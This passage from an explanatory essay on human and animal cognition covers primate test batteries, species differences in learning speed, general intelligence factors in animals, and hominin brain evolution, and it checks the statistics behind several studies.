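| Follow it when the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Follow it when cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Pick the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Find a reward from the noise of a shaken cup | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Find it from the bump it makes under a cloth | 83 | 68 | 64 |
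| Rake in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Use a look, a point or a marker as a clue | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Point out a cup to someone | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Suit a gesture to where someone is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
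| Work out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues think humans evolved special skills for communicating with, copying and understanding other people, and that children use these skills to learn most other things. They conclude that children don't start out with better general intelligence than chimpanzees.

Although children and chimpanzees had equal overall scores on the physical tasks, children were reliably better at four of the ten tasks and chimpanzees at three. The largest difference was in using a stick, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, children averaged 80% on the tasks about cause and effect and chimpanzees 63%.

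The children's lead on the social tasks also depends heavily on one task, copying a solution. This task has only three trials, but it is one of three groups of social tasks that count equally towards the average. Without it, the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial.

Guessing makes the gaps between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks look smaller than they are. A participant who knows the answer on a share k of trials, and guesses between two cups on the rest, scores k + (1 − k)/2. On the noise task, the children's score of 85% implies that they knew the answer on 70% of trials, and the chimpanzees' 61% implies 22%. A participant could succeed by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but, by Herrmann and colleagues' count, on only a third of the social ones. So part of the contrast between physical and social tasks comes from how easy they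 were to get right by luck.

An extra test measured self-control. Experimenters baited only the outer two of three cups, so participants had to skip the middle one. Children did best, followed by chimpanzees and then orangutans. In all three species, individuals who did well on this test also tended to do well on the physical tasks. Self-control is useful for almost any task, so these results fit a general advantage better than a social one.

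Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that humans might be special in understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts. Children did better than chimpanzees on most of the social tasks, but also on the tasks about cause and effect that didn't require them to handle a tool. This explanation is closer to the theory of Penn and colleagues, who think humans gained a new ability to reason about relations. Herrmann and colleagues still suspect that the ability to understand hidden causes evolved first for understanding other people.

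### Monkeys, lemurs, ravens and parrots

Later researchers gave the battery to animals with much smaller brains, and many of them did about as well as apes. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, whose brain has a volume of 1.6 cubic centimetres, against 368 for a chimpanzee. Some of their results, again as percentages, stand here beside those of the children and chimpanzees:

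| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Macaques | Baboons | Ring-tailed lemurs | Mouse lemurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 70 | 69 | 60 | 66 |
| Follow a reward when cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 39 | 73 | 42 | 41 |
| Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a look, a point or a marker as a clue | 84 | 63 | 66 | 71 | 71 | 65 |
| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 57 | 33 | 30 | 11 |
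| Work out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 62 | 82 | 84 | 71 |

Mouse lemurs were as good as chimpanzees at picking the larger amount, though their brains are less than a two-hundredth of the size. Brain size did seem to matter for tracking hidden objects, at which chimpanzees beat every other species tested except baboons. Chimpanzees were also clearly better at using a stick, but Fichtel and colleagues consider that task unfair to animals that can't grip a stick precisely.

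These results make it hard to infer equal capacities from equal scores on the battery. If mouse lemurs and chimpanzees can get the same score, so can a child and a chimpanzee whose capacities differ. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that some physical tasks may have been so easy that every species did well, and some social tasks so hard that every animal did badly.

Two of the social tasks have a different problem. They are doubtful evidence of a human gift for understanding minds, because other primates may succeed at them without that understanding. In one, the last in the table, someone reaches for a cup but can't get at it, or struggles to remove its lid, and the participant has to choose the cup that person wanted. Ring-tailed lemurs did almost as well as children and far better than chimpanzees. Lemurs probably don't understand intentions better than chimpanzees do, and may just have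 gone for the cup nearest the moving hand. In the other task, macaques followed a person's gaze more often than children did, which may be little more than a reflex. The children's lead in copying is much more secure, because none of the other primates came close, though the smaller ones may have found the tubes awkward to handle.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted 15 of the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered with their beaks. The ravens took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, and were already performing at their full level at four months. They scored much like adult apes on amounts, cause and effect, and the social tasks, but not on tracking objects in space. The two main experimenters had helped to raise the ravens, which may have made them unusually attentive to people.

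Four species of parrot did badly on the same battery, although parrots do well on many other tests of intelligence. Some tasks didn't suit their bodies. Fichtel and colleagues add that the parrots may have had little reason to try, since an animal that picks one of two cups at random still gets food half the time. In another experiment, marmosets and squirrel monkeys remembered better when they had nine places to choose from instead of two, so that a guess would be right only 11% of the time.

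### How fast humans and other animals learn

The battery measures what an animal does when it first meets a problem. How widely an animal can learn depends more on how much practice it needs, and species differ much more in this than in what the battery measures.

In one test, an animal sees three objects, two alike and one different, and finds food by tipping over the odd one. Cantlon and Piantadosi report the following numbers of trials before different species got 90% right:

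| Learners | Trials to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 |

They describe 203 trials as "one fifth" of what the chimpanzees needed, but it is about one eleventh. They may have compared it with 1,152, the number of trials the chimpanzees took to reach 60%. The correction strengthens their case. The figures come from small experiments in the 1960s, and a child who knows the word "different" has a head start, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight. But a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident.

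A related test uses pairs of objects, such as a cylinder and a cube, one of which always hides food. Once the animal has learned which, the experimenter brings a new pair. The animal has to guess on the first trial with each pair, but it can get every later trial right by staying with the first object it chose if that object had food and switching if it didn't. Apes pick up this rule faster than monkeys from Africa and Asia do, and those monkeys pick it up faster than lemurs and their relatives do. Young children need only a fraction of the trials that apes and monkeys need.

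Some experimenters then swap the rewards, so that the food is under the object that used to be empty. Apes adapt quickly, as if they had learned a general strategy. Lemurs can learn new pairs quickly but tend to relearn each swap from the beginning. So species with similar scores on the battery can learn very differently, and a battery that doesn't test learning will leave out much of what a general capacity is supposed to explain.

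The gap is also wide for sequences. In one experiment, humans needed about 30 trials to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy, while macaques needed 400. In another kind of test, squares light up one after another and participants must touch them in the same order. Humans did better than chance with up to six squares, but baboons did so consistently only with three or four. The bonobos that failed the test of colour sequences fit the same pattern, though they may not have understood the task.

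Claims about how many pictures each species can remember are weaker. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that humans can remember more than 2,500 new pictures after one five-hour session, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. They also cite an estimate that human memory has 50 times the capacity of a baboon's. But the human volunteers only had to say which of two pictures they had seen before, while the baboons had to learn which of two responses went with each picture. The baboons were also still learning when the experiment ended, so nobody knows their limit.

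Many of these comparisons don't involve chimpanzees. A baboon's memory is at best indirect evidence about what changed after the human and chimpanzee lines split. The odd-one-out test is more relevant, and so is a version of the card game in which players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs. In the card game, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while humans could manage twelve.

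### Why the age of the children matters

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they tested people of different ages. Herrmann and colleagues chose children too young for school to have changed how they think. The children who learned the odd-one-out rule quickly were between three and six, and many of the memory experiments used adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention an old claim that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. If that is roughly right, Herrmann and colleagues tested children just before they would have begun to outperform apes.

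Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave an adapted battery of physical and social tasks to children aged two to four and to chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages. At two, the children did about as well as the apes on the physical tasks. By four, they were ahead, and the apes had barely improved. The children were already ahead on the social tasks at two, and their lead grew. According to Pika and colleagues, the study showed that children developed faster than apes and differed from them most in social skills.

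The view that humans have more general capacity predicts this general lead, but so does a social theory. Four-year-olds have had two more years than two-year-olds to learn from other people, and much of what they learn, including words such as "behind" and "more", helps with problems involving cups. On that account, the lead on physical tasks is a result of the lead on social ones.

The social lead comes first, which favours the social theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others demands more capacity, because the learner has to take in information at another person's pace. This is reasonable for a long procedure, but it doesn't explain the battery very well. Watching someone shake a tube until food falls out is not complicated. Tracking a reward while cups swap places also has to happen at the experimenter's pace, and chimpanzees did that better than the children.

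Giving the odd-one-out test to children of two and a half would help show when the human advantage in learning develops. If they needed about 2,000 trials, as chimpanzees do, the advantage would probably develop later, and researchers could look for what changes around the age of three. If they needed only a few hundred, that would mean the children who took the original battery were already much better learners than the apes, and the battery failed to detect the difference.

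### Ayumu and the numerals

A chimpanzee named Ayumu became famous for seeming to reverse the usual result. He lived at Kyoto University's primate research institute, where his mother, Ai, had learned to use numerals. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) taught Ayumu and other chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest task, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before turning into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced.

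When the numerals stayed visible for 0.65 seconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% right. When they were visible for only 0.21 seconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, but Ayumu stayed near 80%. Newspapers and documentaries reported that a chimpanzee had a better memory than humans, and the researchers compared his ability to photographic memory.

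But the students were beginners, while Ayumu had practised a great deal. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a year of training with four sessions a week and 50 trials a session, or roughly 10,000 trials. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then beat him comfortably.

Ayumu's record shows that at least one chimpanzee could take in five items at a glance and keep them in order, which counts against the view that apes can hold only two or three items in mind. After so much training, though, he may have seen the numerals as a single familiar pattern, as a chess player sees a castled king. His record isn't evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory than humans. Other chimpanzees did less well, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that with six numerals chimpanzees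 got 65% right and humans 80%.

The episode is also a reason for caution about comparisons that humans win, because in those the human has usually had years of practice with sequences and the animal hasn't.

### Weighing evidence and following a pretence

Some recent experiments have found abilities in apes that many researchers had expected only in humans. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) studied whether chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary would change their minds for good reasons. A chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food through a window, and others were weak, such as hearing something rattle.

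The chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the second clue was stronger. An animal could do this by always following the most striking clue, so the team ran further experiments. In one, chimpanzees were more willing to abandon their first choice after the team undermined the original evidence, for example by showing that the rattle came from a stone. The chimpanzees also treated new evidence differently from a repetition of the old evidence.

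All of these results together are hard to explain unless chimpanzees keep some track of why they believe something, which counts against a theory that only humans can do this. The experiments don't show that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is small, because they involved few animals and only two or three boxes, and didn't measure how children would do on the same problems. People can also revise beliefs about things they have never seen, such as the age of the Earth, using evidence that others collected.

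Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye (2026) tested pretence in Kanzi, the bonobo who grew up among people. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, pretended to tip the juice out of one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. About two thirds of the time, he chose the cup that should still have held imaginary juice, while guessing would be right half the time. He got a similar result with imaginary grapes. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice nearly four times in five, so he apparently didn't think the pretend juice was real.

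If Kanzi was following the pretence, at least one ape could represent a situation that he knew wasn't actual, which is part of what Suddendorf means by building scenarios. A simpler possibility is that he avoided the cup that somebody had just tipped. An experimenter could check this by tipping both cups and then refilling one, so that an ape couldn't choose correctly just by avoiding a tipped cup. Kanzi died in 2025, so nobody can run that test with him. He was also a very unusual bonobo, and the result may be better evidence of what an ape can learn from decades with people than of what bonobos do without them.

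### Whether the comparison is fair

The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins think that most comparisons of apes and children are unfair, particularly on social tasks. The children grow up in families, where adults point things out to them, while the apes usually grow up in zoos, laboratories or sanctuaries. Many of the apes in African sanctuaries are orphans. So the two groups differ in upbringing as well as species, and often in age and in how they are tested. If apes raised in good homes read gestures better than children raised in a bad orphanage, nobody would attribute the difference to genes.

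The original battery had several of these problems. The experimenters were all human. The children, unlike the apes, had a parent in the room. The chimpanzees ranged from 3 to 21 years old, while every child was two and a half. The clues were things like pointing, which the children had seen thousands of times.

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether a human or a member of the animal's own species took part. They also measured how willing the participants were to approach strange people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, but boldness made no difference to anyone's social score. If the apes had been generally uncomfortable, they should also have done badly on the physical tasks, which involved the same people and equipment.

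These are good replies to the suggestion that the apes were frightened or bored, but not to the suggestion that they had had less practice with human gestures, which would affect their results on social tasks but not on physical ones. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011), including Hopkins, found that apes raised in language research projects did better than other captive apes on the battery's social tasks, but no better on its physical ones. So upbringing can produce the same kind of difference that Herrmann and colleagues attribute to evolution.

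Upbringing may not explain the whole difference. Apes that lived closely with humans, such as Gua, Viki and Kanzi, still learned far less than humans can. The fairness objection is also weaker against the results on learning, because neither species has much everyday experience of tipping over the odd one of three wooden blocks. But the objection does mean that the social gap in the battery, 74% for humans against 36% for chimpanzees, is probably larger than the inherited difference.

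### Whether the results would repeat

Few places keep enough apes for large experiments, so much of what psychologists believe about ape minds comes from a few animals at a few sites. The battery had a larger sample than most studies, with more than a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children, so its averages are unlikely to be flukes. A later study of bonobos had similar results. Scores for individual animals are much less reliable, because most tasks had few trials. An animal that guesses between two cups six times has about a one in nine chance of getting at least five right.

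Some of the later samples were very small. Schmitt and colleagues tested five baboons. On the task of getting the attention of someone who might be looking away, two of them scored 100%, and the average was 45%. The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of uncertainty, ran from below zero to above 100%, so it included every possible score. With samples this small, finding no difference between monkeys and apes is weak evidence that there isn't one.

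Manuel Bohn and colleagues (2023) gave great apes at Leipzig Zoo the same five tasks every two weeks for about a year and a half to see whether their results would stay consistent. Average scores were fairly stable, and four of the five tasks reliably measured differences between individuals. The study doesn't show that apes elsewhere would perform the same way. Apes that take part in experiments every week may also have learned a lot about how experiments work.

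Striking results from one animal need the most caution. Ayumu, Kanzi and Sarah, the chimpanzee who solved the padlock analogy, were all remarkable individuals with unusual training. One animal's success can show that an ape is able to do a task, but neither one success nor one failure can establish what apes are generally like.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could find out much more by measuring learning instead of first attempts, and by varying one thing at a time. Suppose children and chimpanzees learn to open new boxes, some with two parts to move and others with four. Half the learners watch a member of their own species open the box. The other half watch what psychologists call a ghost display, in which hidden threads move the parts at the same speed. Both groups receive the same information, and the only difference is whether they see someone open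 the box.

The theories then make different predictions. Here are invented figures for how many times as many demonstrations a chimpanzee would need as a child:

| | Two parts, ghost display | Four parts, ghost display | Two parts, live demonstrator | Four parts, live demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have more general capacity | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Humans have special social skills | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

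If the gap comes from capacity, it should grow with the number of parts, with or without a demonstrator. If it comes from social skill, it should appear when there is somebody to learn from, even with a simple box. To test the sequence hypothesis, the researchers could make half the boxes open only if the learner moved the parts in the right order, and the other half open in any order. A human lead on only the first kind would be hard to explain by general capacity. The researchers could also test the ability to compare relations by checking whether learners can apply what they learned to a box that works the same way but looks completely different.

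The boxes should have parts that are hard to name, so that children can't talk themselves through the steps. The chimpanzees should include some that grew up with people and some that didn't, and if the children have a parent nearby, every chimpanzee should have a familiar companion nearby too. Several sites would need to publish their predictions and then run the same procedure.

The children should range from two to six years old. The older ones are quite likely to show a mixed result, since by then good social skills would have helped them learn generally useful strategies, and a good memory would have helped them learn from people. The two-year-olds would be the most informative because they have had the least time for one advantage to lead to the other.

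## Whether other animals have a general factor of intelligence

Most of these tests compared the average scores of species. Psychologists can also test whether individuals within a species who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people and attributed it to a general factor, *g*. If other animals have something similar, generality may be older than humans, and the step from chimpanzees would have extended it instead of creating it. The strength of that inference depends partly on what the factor is and how statisticians obtain it.

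### How to extract a general factor

Suppose several hundred people take tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory. The correlation between scores on two tests can range from −1 to +1, and is 0 if a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. In this example, the correlation is 0.48 between reasoning and vocabulary, 0.40 between reasoning and memory, and 0.30 between vocabulary and memory.

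If the tests have only one thing in common, a factor that nobody can observe directly, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their *loadings*. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.40 and dividing by 0.30 therefore gives the square of the loading for reasoning, 0.64, so reasoning has a loading of 0.8. Vocabulary then has a loading of 0.6 and memory 0.5.

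Three tests are too few to check the assumption of a single factor, but adding a fourth makes a check possible. If a drawing test correlates 0.32 with reasoning, its loading should be 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, and it should correlate 0.24 with vocabulary and 0.20 with memory. If it correlates 0.50 with memory instead, one factor isn't enough to explain the results.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the test's variance (how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. In the example, this is 64% for reasoning, 36% for vocabulary and 25% for memory, an average of about 42%. In real batteries of human tests, the average is about 40%.

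LessWrong's *General intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and English, and concludes that the English score predicts 67% of the variation in French. The share of variation predicted is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 45%. The French scores had a correlation of 0.88 with a general score based on all the tests, which therefore accounts for about 77% of their variation.

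Many animal studies use a slightly different method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. It gives higher percentages because it includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. In the example with three tests, it gives 60% instead of 42%. Even if five tests had nothing in common, the best total would capture a fifth of the variance, and in a small sample chance would push that share higher.

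### Why pigeons that fly faster don't explain flight

Whether individuals within a species differ on a general factor is a separate question from whether species do. Burkart and colleagues write *g* for a factor within a species and *G* for one between species.

LessWrong explains the difference with pigeons. Some pigeons fly slightly faster or turn more tightly than others, and a statistician might find a "Fly-Q" that predicts each bird's performance on many measures of flight. But someone trying to build the first flying machine needs to know how birds stay in the air at all. Every healthy pigeon has wings, so wings don't explain the differences between healthy pigeons and can't show up in Fly-Q. Fly-Q might mostly reflect which birds have worn feathers or a lung infection.

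*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a feature of the population sampled and doesn't measure how general any one member is. A colony of clones with identical abilities would have no *g*, however clever they were. Whatever lets humans learn rocketry may likewise be present in nearly everyone and therefore contribute little to *g*.

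Scores on two tests can even be negatively correlated within each species and positively correlated across species. Suppose three animals of one species score 9 and 11, 10 and 10, and 11 and 9 on the two tests, while three of another species score 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. Within each species, the animals that do better on one test do worse on the other, but the first species scores far higher on both.

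### Individuals of the same species

The best evidence for *g* outside humans comes from mice. Researchers have often given them the same five tasks, which include finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning what to fear. In the largest sample that Burkart and colleagues list, 241 mice, a general factor accounted for 38% of the variance, a share similar to that of human *g*. But if all five tasks were equally correlated, a first component of that size would imply a correlation of only about 0.22 between any two, so a mouse's maze score would predict about 5% of the variance in its odour score.

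The mouse factor seems to involve more than temperament. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but didn't improve their scores. Mice with a high *g* also did better on harder problems outside the standard battery, such as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. In a study of 29 mice, training working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) raised *g*. But not every study has found a general factor. In one with 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19% of the variance.

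Studies of monkeys are much smaller. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) found a general factor in the scores of 22 cotton-top tamarins on a large set of tasks. In a study of 30 rhesus macaques, a factor accounted for 48% of the variance on six measures. However, the macaques ranged from young adults to animals aged 29 or older, and their scores on the factor fell with age. Ageing can make all of an animal's abilities decline together, so a sample with such a wide age range could show a general factor even if the abilities were otherwise separate.

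The results for chimpanzees conflict. In *The Structure of Individual Differences* (2010), Herrmann's team reanalysed the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 of the 16 tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Neither species had a single general factor. Both had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which combined some physical tasks with some social ones, while the children had separate factors for physical and social tasks. The team took this to support its view that humans evolved special social skills.

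But the battery didn't detect *g* in the children either, and human *g* is among the best-established findings in psychology, so the chimpanzees' results are weak evidence that they lack a general factor. Perhaps *g* is harder to detect in two-year-olds, or with a battery that includes social tasks, which most human intelligence tests don't. The chimpanzees' lack of a separate social factor is also doubtful. They hardly ever copied a demonstrated solution, for example, and when nearly every animal fails a task, their scores vary too little to correlate with anything.

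William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. About half of the variation in this factor was associated with genetic differences, and the results were similar when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tasks again two years later.

Part of the conflict comes from whether statisticians *rotate* the factors, which means describing the same correlations along new axes. Suppose a spatial task has a loading of 0.6 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second factor that contrasts spatial tasks with social ones, and a social task has loadings of 0.6 and −0.3. After rotation, the spatial task has loadings of 0.64 and 0.21, and the social task has loadings of 0.21 and 0.64. The original loadings suggest a general ability and the rotated ones suggest two separate abilities, though both imply the same correlation of 0.27 between the tasks. Hopkins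 and colleagues' chimpanzees appeared to lack *g* when the factors were rotated and to have it when they weren't.

The choice of tasks also affects whether a general factor appears. Flaim and Blaisdell, in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, found two components in their pigeons' scores, but only one, resembling *g*, when they left out a test of reaction time. A battery can also produce a single factor by testing the same ability several times. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, pheasants' scores showed a single factor on a battery that tested only how well they learned to tell colours apart. Human *g* depends less on which tests are used. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a large group of people will rank in much the same order on two different but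 equally varied sets of tests.

In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 great apes of four species, in ten sessions over a year and a half. Individuals had stable strengths and weaknesses, but their scores on different social tasks were unrelated, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*. Bohn told Discover Wildlife that the team didn't find the clusters of abilities one would expect from humans. Repeated testing makes each ape's score more reliable, but with only 48 animals the margin of error on a correlation is nearly 0.3 either way, so the study could easily miss a correlation as weak as those among the mice.

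### Differences between species

Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006) looked for *G* by combining hundreds of published experiments on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. They sorted the experiments into nine types. In one type, an animal sees several crossed strings, only one tied to food, and may pull just one. According to *Apes, not Monkeys, Ace IQ Tests* (2006), a press release from Duke University, the great apes did much better than monkeys and lemurs, and no species was especially good at one type of problem. Burkart and colleagues report that a single general factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings.

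Deaner's team wanted to answer an old objection, that a species may do badly on a test because it finds the equipment awkward or the food dull. The psychologist Euan Macphail even claimed that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in intelligence at all. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews his claim. Awkward equipment should favour different species in different experiments, so it can't easily explain why the same species keep doing best. This reply is good, but it works less well for traits that would help a species in every experiment, such as being calm around people.

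Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and species that scored high on it tended to have large brains and to do well in Deaner's analysis. Species with a higher *G* in Deaner's analysis also did better when Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) later compared self-control across multiple species.

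Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, reached a less general picture. They reanalysed the scores of 99 individuals from four species of great ape and three of monkey, on 17 tasks. The tasks covered self-control, memory, following food as cups swapped places, and choosing which cloth or string to pull. Their statistical model divided the variance as follows:

| Source of the differences | Individual scores | Species averages |
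|---|---|---|
| Some species do better on everything | 17% | 24% |
| Some species do better in particular domains | 17% | 32% |
| Left over | 66% | 44% |

Spider monkeys did best at choosing the right cloth or string, orangutans did best at self-control, and the great apes weren't better than the monkeys overall. Amici and colleagues conclude that the primate mind is at least partly modular.

Comparing their 17% with Deaner's 85% would be misleading, because individual scores contain a lot of noise that averages remove. Without the leftover variance, the general part makes up 50% of the differences between species on individual scores and about 43% on averages. Both figures are still much lower than Deaner's analysis suggests.

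Burkart and colleagues reply that seven species are too few to detect *G*, and that these seven had similar overall abilities. The second point is plausible, since height matters a lot in basketball but is a poor guide to which professional is best. Amici and colleagues did leave out lemurs and their relatives, which were far behind the apes in Deaner's analysis. On the other hand, Deaner's experiments included tool use and learning about objects, which apes are known to be good at, and hardly tested self-control. Amici and colleagues' data are also weakened by having different experimenters test different species, although the pattern was similar among the three monkey species, which were all tested by the same experimenter.

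Primate species probably differ in general intelligence, and also in specialised abilities that broad comparisons tend to hide. The size of the general difference depends heavily on which species and tasks researchers include.

### Correlations without a general ability

Even a well-established general factor could have a cause other than general intelligence. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most species will have a *g*, including species whose minds consist entirely of separate modules. Harmful mutations often damage several parts of the brain at once, so an animal with many of them will tend to do badly across tasks.

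Suppose the animals in a population each have one module for smell and another for navigation, and scores on the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If half the population then carries a mutation that lowers both scores by 2 units, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5 across the whole population, even though the modules share no processing. In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that human test scores also correlate with health and height, which nobody would explain by a general ability to think.

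Abilities may also become correlated as an animal grows up, if they help one another. A child with a good memory learns more words, and words make many things easier to remember. Memory and vocabulary would then be correlated even without a common cause.

Burkart and colleagues accept that a statistical factor needs independent support before anyone treats it as general intelligence. Their best support is the experiment in which training one ability raised the mice's *g*. Mutations can't explain that increase, because training doesn't remove them. Arslan and colleagues answer that comparable training studies in humans haven't established such wide benefits.

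Mutations that vary among individuals can't explain *G*, as Arden and Zietsch acknowledge. Burkart and colleagues also argue that if species had evolved their modules separately, each species would have its own pattern of strengths, and there would be no reason for the same species to do well at nearly everything. *G* also wouldn't correlate with brain size, because a specialised module needs little brain tissue. Arden and Zietsch think bigger or better-insulated brains could improve many separate abilities at once. If so, *G* would be real but would come from physical properties of the brain that those abilities share.

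In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objects that the review uses "general intelligence" in several ways that aren't equivalent. Burkart and colleagues distinguish the statistical factor from general intelligence in a broad sense, which they define by reasoning and flexible behaviour. But they also discuss mechanisms that work in many domains, such as working memory, and evidence for one of these three isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, a mouse could have an excellent working memory and still be unable to learn anything very unlike what mice normally do.

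The most relevant test for breadth of learning would be to teach animals a solution in one domain and see whether those with a high *g* are better at applying it in another. Burkart and colleagues proposed this test, and at the time nobody had done it with rodents or primates.

### Whether generality is older than humans

Generality, in the sense of broad learning ability, almost certainly existed before humans. Apes and monkeys learn rules that work with new objects, and some species do so faster than others. According to the evidence for *G*, species that are good at one kind of problem are often good at others, so natural selection could have acted on something general long before hominins existed. The evidence for *g* adds less, for the same reason that Fly-Q wouldn't explain flight.

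Researchers derived *G* from studies of other primates, so humans could be ahead for reasons unrelated to it. If the human step only extended existing abilities, we would expect humans to be furthest ahead on the tests that also separate apes from monkeys. The odd-one-out test fits this pattern, since chimpanzees learned it faster than monkeys did, and young children were ahead of chimpanzees by far more. Copying a demonstrated solution doesn't fit, because apes were hardly better at it than monkeys and lemurs. Humans seem to have greatly extended an older ability to learn rules, and may have added something new in how they learn from one another.

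## Whether the change in the human line was sudden

Tests on living animals can compare humans only with other living species, none of which is our ancestor. Chimpanzees are our cousins, whose line has been evolving separately for as long as ours, and every other hominin on our side of the split is extinct. If each generation of hominins had learned very slightly better than the last, a leap would still seem to separate humans from chimpanzees, because all the earlier generations are gone. The gap between the living species is therefore no evidence of a leap, as Suddendorf pointed out in his reply to Penn and colleagues. A real leap would leave the same gap, so it isn't evidence of a gradual path either.

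Some differences between humans and chimpanzees may come from changes in the chimpanzee line. Humans have longer thumbs relative to their fingers than chimpanzees do, which helps them grip small tools firmly. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), the common ancestor probably already had a relatively long thumb, in which case the chimpanzee line lost it.

Geneticists estimate when the human and chimpanzee lines split from the differences that have built up in their DNA. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million. The oldest fossil claimed to be a hominin, a skull from Chad, is also about 7 million years old. If the later dates for the split are right, the skull is too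 old to be a hominin's.

Here is a short timeline, with most of the dates for tools and fire taken from Key:

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.5 to 7 million | The human and chimpanzee lines part |
| 4.2 million | Australopiths appear, upright walkers with brains about the size of an ape's |
| 3.3 million | Oldest stone tools yet found, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus* spreads from Africa into Eurasia, and hand-axes appear at about the same time |
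| 780,000 | Oldest firm evidence of fire use |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures |
| 300,000 | Oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* |
| 40,000 | Neanderthals die out |
| 12,000 | Farming begins |
| 5,000 | Writing begins |

These dates are minimum ages, except those for the split and the end of the Neanderthals, because archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first example of anything. Key uses the spacing of the known sites to estimate that hominins were flaking stone by about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before Lomekwi.

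### How fast brains grew

Fossil skulls don't contain brains, but researchers can measure the space inside them, which is slightly larger than the brain was. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages:

| Species | Average volume, in millilitres | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| Living chimpanzees | 405 | |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
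| *Australopithecus africanus* | 461 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
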